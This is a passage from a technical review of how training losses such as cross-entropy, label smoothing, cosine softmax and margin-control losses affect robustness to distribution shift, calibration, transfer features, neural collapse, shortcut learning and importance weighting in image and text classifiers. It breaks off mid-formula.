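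All these gains are small compared with the accuracy lost under distribution shift. Networks trained with cosine softmax still misclassify three out of four sketches. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, training on varied distortions improved accuracy on corrupted images about six times as much as cosine softmax did here.

Changing the training images improved ordinary accuracy at least as much as changing the loss. When Kornblith and colleagues used Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, accuracy with plain cross-entropy rose from 77.0% to 78.0%, and accuracy with cosine softmax reached 78.4%. Combining several of the alternative losses and last-layer penalties, however, was no better than using one, which suggests that they all improve accuracy in much the same way.

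### Probabilities from a loss that is not proper

In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing gave more reliable probabilities than cross-entropy on ordinary ImageNet images, even though the probabilities that minimize its loss are distorted. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.016 for label smoothing and 0.073 for cross-entropy.

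The theory of proper losses applies to unlimited data. Here the cross-entropy networks classified 94% of the training images correctly but only 77% of the test images. Their confidence fit the training images too closely and was therefore too high on the test images, and label smoothing happened to lower it.

After a simple correction, cross-entropy became better calibrated than label smoothing. Kornblith and colleagues divided each network's logits by a single number, fitted on images held out from training. This lowered the calibration error to 0.027 for cross-entropy but raised it to 0.044 for label smoothing. Better probabilities are therefore a weak reason to switch to label smoothing if some labelled data are available for this correction. They did not test whether the correction still works after a shift.

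### Features for new classes

ImageNet-trained networks are often a starting point for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues tested how well they transfer to eight datasets with different classes, such as dishes, flowers and car models. In one test they kept the network fixed and trained a new linear classifier on the features that normally enter its last layer. In another they fine-tuned the whole network.

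| Training loss | Class separation | Cars, fixed features | Eight datasets, fixed features | Eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 60.3% | 76% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 54.8% | 74% | 86.3% |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 45.4% | 70% | 85.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 36.7% | 66% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 15.3% | 48% | 85.6% |

With fixed features, the losses rank in almost the reverse of their order on shifted ImageNet images. On average, cosine softmax is 10 points worse than cross-entropy, and squared error is 28 points worse. Fine-tuning removes nearly all of the difference. The best of the nine objectives then beats cross-entropy by 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant. The two normalising losses stay about a point behind, mostly because of one dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes.

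The class separation in the table compares how far apart the features of two images are if the images belong to the same class with how far apart they are in general:

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes)/(average distance overall)

Distance here means one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. A class separation of 1 means that all images of a class have features pointing in the same direction. To tell one convertible from another, a classifier needs the differences between images that ImageNet labels as convertibles, and a loss that pulls all convertibles together shrinks these differences.

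Kornblith and colleagues also found evidence for this explanation within a single loss, by training networks with cosine softmax at temperatures from 0.01 to 0.08. Class separation rose from 0.236 to 0.770 over this range, while accuracy on cars with fixed features fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. The lowest temperature gave the worst ImageNet accuracy, 74.9%, but the best features for nearly all the other datasets.

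Tighter classes do no harm if the new task has the same classes. In one of the eight datasets, 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes, and most of the alternative losses did slightly better than cross-entropy. When Kornblith and colleagues used 40,000 new ImageNet images to relearn the original 1,000 classes from fixed features, the features from plain cross-entropy gave the worst results.

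This helps explain why cosine softmax can do better on sketches of familiar classes and much worse at distinguishing car models. But class separation does not explain the differences in robustness between losses. Squared error has by far the highest separation, yet it is worse than cross-entropy on renditions and only 0.6 points better on sketches. The two normalising losses do best on both, and the experiments do not show why.

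The harm to fixed features also appeared on images very unlike photographs. Kornblith and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find five conditions in chest X-rays, using features from the ImageNet networks. On a test set of 22,431 X-rays, features from plain cross-entropy were significantly better than all the others for four conditions and tied for best for the fifth.

### Differences in the last layers

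Kornblith and colleagues measured whether the same pairs of images had similar representations in corresponding layers of two networks. The pairs matched for most of the network, regardless of the loss, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third. With plain cross-entropy, 93% of the features entering the last layer were non-zero, compared with less than 25% for squared error and the two normalising losses.

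Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, which would explain why it removes most of the effect of the original loss. The result also suggests that a new loss will do little about a failure that begins in the early layers, such as picking up texture but losing an object's outline. This is less certain, because Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers on ordinary ImageNet images, and layers that respond alike to photographs could still respond differently to sketches.

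### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network has fitted its training data, the features entering the last layer often settle into a regular pattern called neural collapse. All training images of a class have nearly the same features. The class averages are equally far from their common centre and as far apart from each other as possible, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the direction from the centre to that class's average.

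*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) proves that cross-entropy, label smoothing and the focal loss all have this pattern as their optimum. The proof replaces the network with a simpler problem, in which training freely chooses each image's features and the last layer's weights to minimise the average loss plus weight decay on both.

The first step concerns the logits of the wrong classes. If k is the correct class, cross-entropy satisfies

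log(1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zₖ)) ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) exp(t/(K − 1)))

where j runs over the K − 1 wrong classes and t is the sum of the differences zⱼ − zₖ. The two sides are equal only if all the wrong classes have the same logit. For example, if the correct logit is 2 and the two wrong ones are 1 and −1, the loss is 0.35. If both wrong logits are 0, t is the same but the loss is only 0.24.

For a given t, label smoothing and the focal loss, like cross-entropy, are lowest when the model gives every wrong class the same probability. This is because label smoothing only adds a multiple of t to cross-entropy, and the focal loss always rises and falls with cross-entropy.

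Making t more negative generally lowers the loss, at least up to a point, but it requires larger features and weights, which weight decay penalises. Zhou and colleagues show that each loss has a single best value of t, and that the collapsed pattern achieves it with the smallest penalty. The choice between these losses therefore affects the size of the pattern but not its shape.

Zhou and colleagues also studied whether training can get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. In the simplified problem, cross-entropy and label smoothing have no such minima. For the focal loss, they proved this only for the region where every training example's correct class gets a probability of at least 0.21. Their proof does not cover squared error, but other researchers have shown that squared error also leads to collapse.

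Zhou and colleagues compared these three losses and squared error, and found that the differences in test accuracy shrank when networks were wider and trained for longer. On CIFAR-10, the largest difference was 1.04 points for a narrow network after 100 passes over the data, and 0.36 points for a network eight times as wide after 800 passes. On miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, the same change reduced the difference from 2.8 points to 0.9.

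### What the shared optimum leaves open

The proof cannot show which loss is more robust to distribution shift, because the simplified problem leaves out the images. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network could collapse each class's features by recognising the animal, and another by recognising the ground. Both would produce the same ideal pattern of training features, but only the first would recognise a cow on a beach. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary accuracy and left robustness to future work.

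The theorem also requires the same number of training examples in every class and more features than classes. It describes the end of training, which many networks never reach. Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet networks classified between 92% and 94% of their training images correctly. With cross-entropy, class separation was 0.35, compared with 1 at full collapse. It had peaked early in training and then fallen.

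The two papers are therefore consistent. Losses that share an optimum can still produce different networks if training stops well before reaching it, and Kornblith and colleagues stopped training where accuracy on held-out images was highest. Training every network to full collapse might reduce the differences between losses, but the results on class separation suggest that it would also make the features less useful for new classes.

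### Collapse and unfamiliar classes

Tightly packed features help a network detect images that belong to none of its classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more tightly packed, or "collapsed", features were better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) but less useful for learning new classes (−0.60).

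Harun and colleagues call the second ability out-of-distribution generalisation. Much like Kornblith and colleagues, they measured it by training a new classifier on the network's features. Their results therefore concern new classes and do not show how collapse affects accuracy on familiar classes after a shift.

They then built a network with both kinds of features. An extra term in the training objective keeps the features in the main part of the network spread out, and two fixed layers after that part encourage collapse. The table gives results for one architecture, VGG17, averaged over eight datasets. A missed image is an unfamiliar one that the network accepts as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

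| Features | Unfamiliar images missed | Errors of a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| New network, spread-out features | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| New network, collapsed features | 65.1% | 66.4% |

Using the collapsed features for detection and the spread-out ones for new classes beats the ordinary network at both tasks, but detection still misses about two-thirds of unfamiliar images. The extra term accounts for only part of the improvement. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that does not depend on the other images in the batch reduced errors on new classes by 10 points.

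Harun and colleagues also found that cross-entropy did better than squared error at both tasks, by 6.7 points for detection and 17.7 points for new classes. A loss can therefore be worse at both tasks, even though stronger collapse helps one and hurts the other. Squared error's much lower score on new classes agrees with the results of Kornblith and colleagues.

More recently, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy with three losses that differ more from it. For *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, they trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss on three datasets. Prototype loss pulls each image's features towards a central point for its class. Triplet loss pulls an image's features closer to those of an image in the same class than to those of an image in a different class. Average precision loss rewards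 the network for ranking the images of a class above all others.

The table shows the results on 200 ImageNet classes. The last two columns give the AUROC for ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

| Training objective | Accuracy on familiar classes | AUROC, similar unfamiliar images | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Average precision loss | 86.7% | 82.5% | 90.5% |
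| Prototype loss | 86.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| Triplet loss | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss across the three datasets, but on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, triplet loss and average precision loss were both better at detecting unfamiliar images. Genç and colleagues suggest that triplet loss becomes harder to use with many classes because informative sets of three images are harder to find.

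Part of these differences may come from how Genç and colleagues measured unfamiliarity. They used the distance to the nearest training image for triplet loss, but the predicted probabilities for the other objectives. They also used only one small architecture and did not measure accuracy on familiar classes after a shift. The gains of two or three points from cosine softmax on sketches and corrupted images are more relevant evidence about that accuracy.

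## How cross-entropy can favour shortcuts over reliable features

When a shortcut carries information about the label that the stable feature lacks, the best predictor for the training data uses the shortcut under any strictly proper loss. In many image tasks, however, the shortcut adds no information beyond the stable feature. For example, whether a photograph shows blond hair depends only on the hair, so a model that recognised hair colour perfectly would gain nothing from using the person's gender. Networks trained with cross-entropy on CelebA still rely on gender to predict hair colour.

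In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why models rely on shortcuts even when the stable feature alone could bring the training loss to zero. They argue that gradient descent on cross-entropy favours models with large margins, and that a model can reach a large margin with smaller weights by using a shortcut than by using the stable feature.

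### Why gradient descent moves towards the maximum margin

On separable data, cross-entropy makes the weights of a linear model with the score w·x grow without bound, but the predicted classes depend only on the direction of w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

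minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

Among all weight vectors of length 1, this direction has the largest minimum margin. The training objective contains no term for the margin or the length of w, so the preference for this direction is an implicit bias, a tendency of the training method to reach one particular solution among many that fit the data equally well.

The bias comes from the exponential tail of the loss. For a large margin m, the logistic loss and the size of its slope are both about e^(−m). Each step of gradient descent therefore moves w by an amount proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢe^(−mᵢ). If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times as much influence as the second. Once w has doubled in length, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins still move w, so w becomes a weighted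 sum of those examples, which is also the form of the maximum-margin separator.

In the earlier example with the inputs (1, 0) and (−3, −1), cross-entropy therefore leads to the same direction as the hinge loss, (1, 0), while squared error gives (1, −2).

The direction of w converges slowly: its error shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps, while the training loss falls roughly as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the error in direction. A model can thus have a tiny training loss and still be far from the maximum margin.

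The theorem also covers other losses with an exponential tail. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the limit does not depend on the starting point or, if the steps are small enough, on their size. Losses that fall more slowly, such as 1/(1 + mᴷ) for large m, do not lead to the maximum margin. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result to a class of deep networks and saw margins keep growing after the networks had fitted small image datasets. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, changes the bias, though Puli and colleagues cite later proofs of a similar tendency for Adam.

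### A model that passes over a perfect feature

Puli and colleagues built a dataset in which one feature always equals the label. Each input has 300 numbers:

x = (10z, y, δ₁, …, δ₂₉₈)

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The other 298 numbers are standard Gaussian noise. Multiplying the shortcut by 10 gives it larger gradients, so a model learns it first, as networks often do with real shortcuts.

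A linear model trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, and its training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes over the data. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples in which the shortcut matched the label, and on about 30% of those in which it didn't. It had classified the training examples with a mismatched shortcut by their noise, which is different in every new example.

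Weight decay did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 features, a very weak penalty brought test accuracy to only about 50%, and stronger penalties made accuracy worse than it was with no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours the shortcut because a small weight on such a large feature has a big effect.

### How the shortcut can need smaller weights

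For a simplified calculation, suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 training examples are exceptions, and that the noise in each exception is perpendicular to the noise in every other example.

A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so ‖w‖² = 1.

A model that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 on it, which adds 0.01 to ‖w‖². This gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. A weight vector along an exception's noise can add the 2 needed to raise its margin to 1. The noise has a squared length of about 300, so this adds 2²/300, or about 0.013, to ‖w‖². For ten exceptions and the shortcut together, ‖w‖² is about 0.143.

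The second model has much smaller weights. When both weight vectors have length 1, the stable feature gives a smallest margin of 1, while the shortcut and the noise together give 2.6. Real noise vectors are not exactly perpendicular, so the noise weights also change the other examples' margins, and the true total is somewhat higher than 0.143.

Puli and colleagues proved a general version. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of exceptions, d the number of features and B the scale of the shortcut. If n is large enough, the maximum-margin separator relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), under three conditions:

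- fewer than a tenth of the training examples are exceptions;
- d is at least C₁k ln(3n), so there is enough noise to memorise the exceptions;
- B is greater than C₂√(d/k), so the shortcut needs only a small weight.

Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance.

The theorem can hold even when there are more examples than features, where people seldom worry about plain logistic regression. But the share of exceptions must then shrink in proportion to 1/ln(3n) as the dataset grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem has a similar limitation.

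The constants in the proof are also very large. The formula for C₁ gives a value above five million, so when there are more examples than features, the guarantee allows a single exception only with over 100 million examples. Such constants are often much larger than necessary, and the calculation with ten exceptions suggests that the effect appears with far fewer examples.

This may not explain the published experiment, which had about 100 exceptions and only three noise features for each. By the same calculation, ‖w‖² is 1.34 for a solution that uses the shortcut and the noise, compared with 1 for one that uses the stable feature. Mixing the two solutions lowers ‖w‖², but the best mixture still relies more on the stable feature. The maximum-margin separator for those data would then be fairly robust, and the model may have failed because training was still far from it.

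### Losses that equalise the margins

A model that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin. The maximum-margin separator only has to give each example a margin of at least 1, so its margins can differ. Puli and colleagues proved that when there are more examples than features, the stable-feature model is the only linear model with equal positive margins on all training examples.

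The shortcut raises the margin of ordinary examples and lowers that of exceptions by the same amount. To make the margins equal again, the noise weights would have to cancel this difference exactly in every example. In the experiment, that means satisfying 1,000 equations with 298 weights. Because the noise is random, the only solution is for the weights on the shortcut and the noise to all be zero.

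Puli and colleagues therefore proposed margin control, a group of losses that fall as the margin grows to a threshold and rise beyond it. In the table, m is the margin, s is the score, ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) is the logistic loss, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

| Loss | Formula | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | ℓ(m(1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.28T |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) for m ≤ u, ℓ(2u − m) for m > u | u |
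| Marg-log | ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + s²) | 2.65 if λ = 0.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λs² | 1.18 if λ = 0.1 |

On the linear dataset, training with these losses brought test accuracy to nearly 100% within 5,000 passes, while accuracy with cross-entropy was still no better than chance after 100,000. A network with one hidden layer gave similar results.

Squared error on the score and label smoothing are both lowest at a finite margin. On the linear dataset, squared error reaches zero only when every margin is 1, so its minimum must also be the stable-feature model. On ImageNet, Kornblith and colleagues found that squared error, label smoothing and a penalty on the logits gave only small gains on shifted images. But ImageNet has no single planted shortcut, and their networks had not fitted all the training images.

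Most modern networks have more parameters than training examples. Many different models can then give every example the same margin, including some that use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. The uniqueness proof does not apply to these networks, so experiments are needed to find out whether margin control helps.

### Results on photographs and comments

Puli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT on CivilComments. They first chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, then repeated the selection without group labels, using average per-class accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two training runs. "With" and "without" refer to whether the validation data had group labels.

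| Loss | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without | CivilComments, with | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| σ-damp | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Marg-log | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
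| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 67.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy in every column. With group labels, the best variant gained about 10 points on each dataset. Without them, the best variant gained 10 points on Waterbirds, 19 on CelebA and 7 on CivilComments. Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with more weight on the first model's mistakes, depended much more on the labels. Its score on CelebA fell from 75.2% to 53.3% without them.

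The size of these gains is uncertain. Each loss was run only twice, and cross-entropy's result on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, nearly as large as the biggest improvement over it there. The baselines also differ between papers. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports worst-group accuracies for ordinary ERM of 72.6% on Waterbirds, 47.2% on CelebA and 69.5% on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure is almost the same as the best margin-control result.

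Class imbalance may account for part of the improvement. In all three datasets, more than three-quarters of the examples belong to one class, so Puli and colleagues tuned separate settings for each class in the margin-control losses. Cross-entropy had no such settings. The worst group on Waterbirds and CelebA typically belongs to the rarer class, waterbirds or blond people, so settings that favour that class could raise worst-group accuracy without making margins more equal. Comparing the margin-control losses with cross-entropy that also had tuned class settings would help to separate the two effects.

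Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one spurious correlation benchmark often do poorly on another, and that some of these benchmarks are not meaningful tests of such methods.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay with cross-entropy on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across these combinations and exceeded 60% with only two. Every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. These losses were therefore less sensitive to the settings, but someone who tuned cross-entropy carefully would gain less from switching to margin control.

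Puli and colleagues think that a high learning rate and strong weight decay can themselves control margins, by making training too unstable for the margins to grow very large. Their best cross-entropy model on CelebA came from the 13th pass over the data, when its average loss was about 0.4 on both the examples that fit the shortcut and the exceptions. With a lower learning rate, the exceptions had a clearly higher loss.

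*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also found that high learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts, across several datasets, networks and optimisers. It attributes this to confident mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails. Examples classified correctly by a large margin have almost no gradient, so these mistakes dominate the updates and push the network away from the shortcut.

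An average loss of 0.4 is far from the limit that Soudry and colleagues studied, in which the loss approaches zero. The maximum-margin theorem describes where training would eventually lead, but people usually stop training networks like these much earlier.

CelebA does not have a perfect stable feature either. Puli and colleagues removed the shortcut by training on a smaller set of photographs with equally sized groups, and σ-damp then reached a worst-group accuracy of 89%. Among its mistakes, they found many blond people whom the dataset labelled as not blond. Margin control can therefore help even when some labels are wrong, but results on CelebA do not directly test a theory that assumes the labels are correct.

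### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) had earlier proposed spectral decoupling for a different reason. Under cross-entropy, an example's influence on training is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.01 at a margin of 4.6. If a network quickly learns one feature that brings most examples from a margin of 0 to 4.6, those examples have only a fiftieth of their original influence on the learning of any other feature.

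One illustration is a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. The arrows do no harm by themselves, but once a network has learned to follow them, learning chess would barely reduce its loss further.

One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with cross-entropy and weight decay when two features differ in strength and are slightly coupled. Their proof applies to very wide networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values. They propose replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared score. In their equations, this removes the coupling, so each example's training no longer depends on the others.

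Puli and colleagues point out that the proof of the starvation theorem assumes that training examples are nearly perpendicular. On their linear dataset, if two examples have the same label and shortcut value, those two features alone contribute 101 to their inner product. The equal-margin theorem therefore covers this dataset but the starvation theorem doesn't, even though spectral decoupling works on it.

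Pezeshki and colleagues also tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to separate digits below five from the rest, with 25% of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but 10% in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with cross-entropy and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

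The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. On coloured images without digits, its accuracy was only 9.4%, the same as the cross-entropy network's. But its predictions from colour were much less confident, so when a digit was present, the shape could outweigh the colour.

This problem differs from the one with a perfect feature, because shape was right only 75% of the time and colour 85% on average. Favouring shape over colour reduced training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test distribution, which was also used to tune the methods they compared it with. Someone with only the training distribution would have had no reason to choose such a strong penalty.

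On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version pulled the scores of each of the two classes towards a separate target with a separate strength, so it had four settings to tune. Puli and colleagues later got a similar worst-group accuracy of 81.4% with spectral decoupling, but better tuning raised their cross-entropy baseline to 72.8%, which reduced the apparent gain from 43 points to 9.

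### Few exceptions and unfinished training

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, started from an even simpler dataset, with no noise and only two features. One is a stable feature that always equals the label, and the other is a shortcut that usually matches it. The maximum-margin separator ignores the shortcut completely, as long as each class has at least one example where the shortcut doesn't match the label. They identified two ways real training departs from this ideal.

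One reason cross-entropy can favour shortcuts is that fitting the few examples a shortcut misclassifies takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. The maximum-margin separator can therefore use the shortcut for most examples and fit the exceptions separately. In a linear model trained on many features of handwritten digits, the weights needed to separate the classes with a margin of 1 grew with the number of examples, perhaps because larger datasets contain more unusual digits.

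Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to fit only the exceptions without the shortcut, divided by the length needed to fit all examples without it. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If there are few exceptions and r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, whereas if r = 0.9, it is at most about 0.11. This argument does not depend on separate noise features, because the model can use details of the digits to memorise the exceptions.

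The other departure comes from stopping training early. At first all examples have about the same loss, so the more numerous ordinary examples push the model towards the shortcut. Later, the gradients are too small to undo this quickly. On the two-feature dataset with 90% agreement, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles near ½ ln 9, or 1.1, while the stable feature's contribution grows only like ln t. The shortcut's relative influence therefore fades very slowly.

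Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a dataset and added a shortcut that matched the label in one copy and conflicted with it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. Exact duplicates do not change the maximum-margin separator, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than networks trained without the duplicates. The maximum margin therefore cannot fully explain why networks are vulnerable to such changes.

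A model can give the shortcut some weight and still predict well. When Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 200 features instead of 300, it relied partly on the shortcut but classified all test examples correctly. With fewer noise features, it is harder to memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, so the model has to use the stable feature to fit them.

### Memorisation

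Bayat and colleagues explained reliance on shortcuts mainly by memorisation. They proved that a linear model trained with cross-entropy and vanishing weight decay relies only on the stable feature if the inputs contain no noise specific to each example. With enough such noise and a large enough shortcut, the model fits all the training examples but follows the shortcut on new ones.

Their remedy uses predictions from networks that did not train on the example in question. They train two networks on random halves of the data, and each makes predictions for the other half. A new network then trains with the loss

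−log softmax(z + log p̄)ₖ

where z stands for its logits, p̄ for the held-out probabilities after a correction, and k for the correct class. With two classes, if the held-out network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, this adds ln 9, or 2.2, to the margin, so the example has little left to contribute. If the probability is 0.1, it subtracts 2.2. The exceptions, which a shortcut-based network gets wrong on held-out data, then have more influence on training.

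With group labels in the validation data, this method reached worst-group accuracies of 88.1% on Waterbirds, 90.5% on CelebA and 74.0% on CivilComments, all higher than the best margin-control results. Without the labels, accuracy hardly changed on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell to 68.1% on CivilComments, compared with 67.2% for ERM. Margin control takes less compute because it needs only one network.

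### Shortcuts under squared error

Large margins are not the only cause of shortcut reliance. Squared error on the score penalises margins above 1, but *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) showed that linear networks trained with it can still rely on the shortcut. The paper analysed data that form clusters, most of which fit the shortcut.

Suppose the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and at distance μ from the origin, and the examples in each cluster have variance σ² in every direction. The size of the trained model's score at the centre of a cluster that holds a share π of the data is

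πμ²/(σ² + πμ²)

The ideal score has size 1. Suppose two clusters each contain 45% of the data, two others each contain 5%, and μ = 3. If the spread within clusters, σ, is 0.1, the scores are 0.998 for the large clusters and 0.978 for the small ones. If σ = 1, they fall to 0.80 and 0.31. Like weight decay, spread within the clusters shrinks the scores. It shrinks those of the small clusters most, so a shift can more easily overturn predictions for them.

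Lim and colleagues also showed that the shortcut can still dominate under spectral decoupling, and observed related patterns in a ResNet-18. Their analysis does not contradict the equal-margin theorem, which assumes a feature that equals the label exactly. When clusters are spread out, a linear model cannot give every example the same margin, and the larger clusters have more influence on the solution.

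A network can have larger margins and still rely less on shortcuts. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam and SGD on a small network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. During training, a coloured patch in the corner always matched the class, so there were no exceptions to memorise. When the colours were swapped in testing, the network trained with Adam did better and relied more on the digits than the one trained with SGD, although its training margins were generally larger. This difference came from the optimiser rather than the loss.

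## Why reweighting training examples often fails, and when the loss restores it

When a shortcut fits most of the training data, the few exceptions have little influence on what a model learns. Many methods for handling distribution shift therefore give the exceptions more weight. But if a network can fit every training example, the extra weight often has no lasting effect. Whether the effect lasts depends partly on how the loss behaves at large margins.

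### The weighted training loss

Suppose training examples follow a distribution p and test examples a distribution q. Importance weighting multiplies the loss of each training example by w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y). The expected weighted loss of a predictor f on training data then equals its expected loss on test data:

E_p[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ p(x, y) · (q(x, y)/p(x, y)) · ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) = E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

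Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. If each training example's loss is weighted by q(x, y)/p(x, y), the average weighted loss on a training sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected test loss, as long as p is above zero wherever q is. The weight simplifies to q(x)/p(x) in covariate shift and to q(y)/p(y) in label shift. If only the group proportions change, the weight is the group's share of the test data divided by its share of the training data.

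Reweighting the Waterbirds training set to match a test set with equal groups gives each of the 56 waterbirds on land a weight of 21.4 and each of the 3,498 landbirds on land a weight of 0.34. The weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, but it can be noisy. If losses vary equally within each group, the weighted average over all 4,795 images is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 650.

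The weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss only for a predictor chosen without looking at the training data. If a network has fitted every example, its weighted loss is near zero whatever the weights are. The weights matter more for a model too limited to fit all the data, because they determine where it makes errors.

### Weights that lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

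The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 models trained with different example weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the random variation. Still, changing the example weights apparently affected the labels no more than changing the seed did.

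Reweighting still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label, and the network could still fit every training label. They added the wrong labels to make the classes overlap. Without overlap, one might expect weights not to matter, because a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat however common cats are.

The effect of importance weighting can take a long time to fade. People usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, but on a paraphrase recognition task, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle. This may explain why others have found importance weighting useful. Lipton and colleagues, for example, trained networks for only ten passes on CIFAR-10 when they used weights to correct for label shift. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning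 on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found a strong early effect that disappeared with further training.

### Why repeated examples do not move the separator

Training with cross-entropy moves a linear model towards the maximum-margin separator, which does not depend on the example weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain this with whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The maximum-margin separator must give every example a margin of at least 1, and repeating this requirement for an example does not change the separator.

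Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general result for linearly separable data and any weights between 1/M and M. After t steps of gradient descent, the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most of order

(ln n + D(p*‖w) + M)/(γ* ln t)

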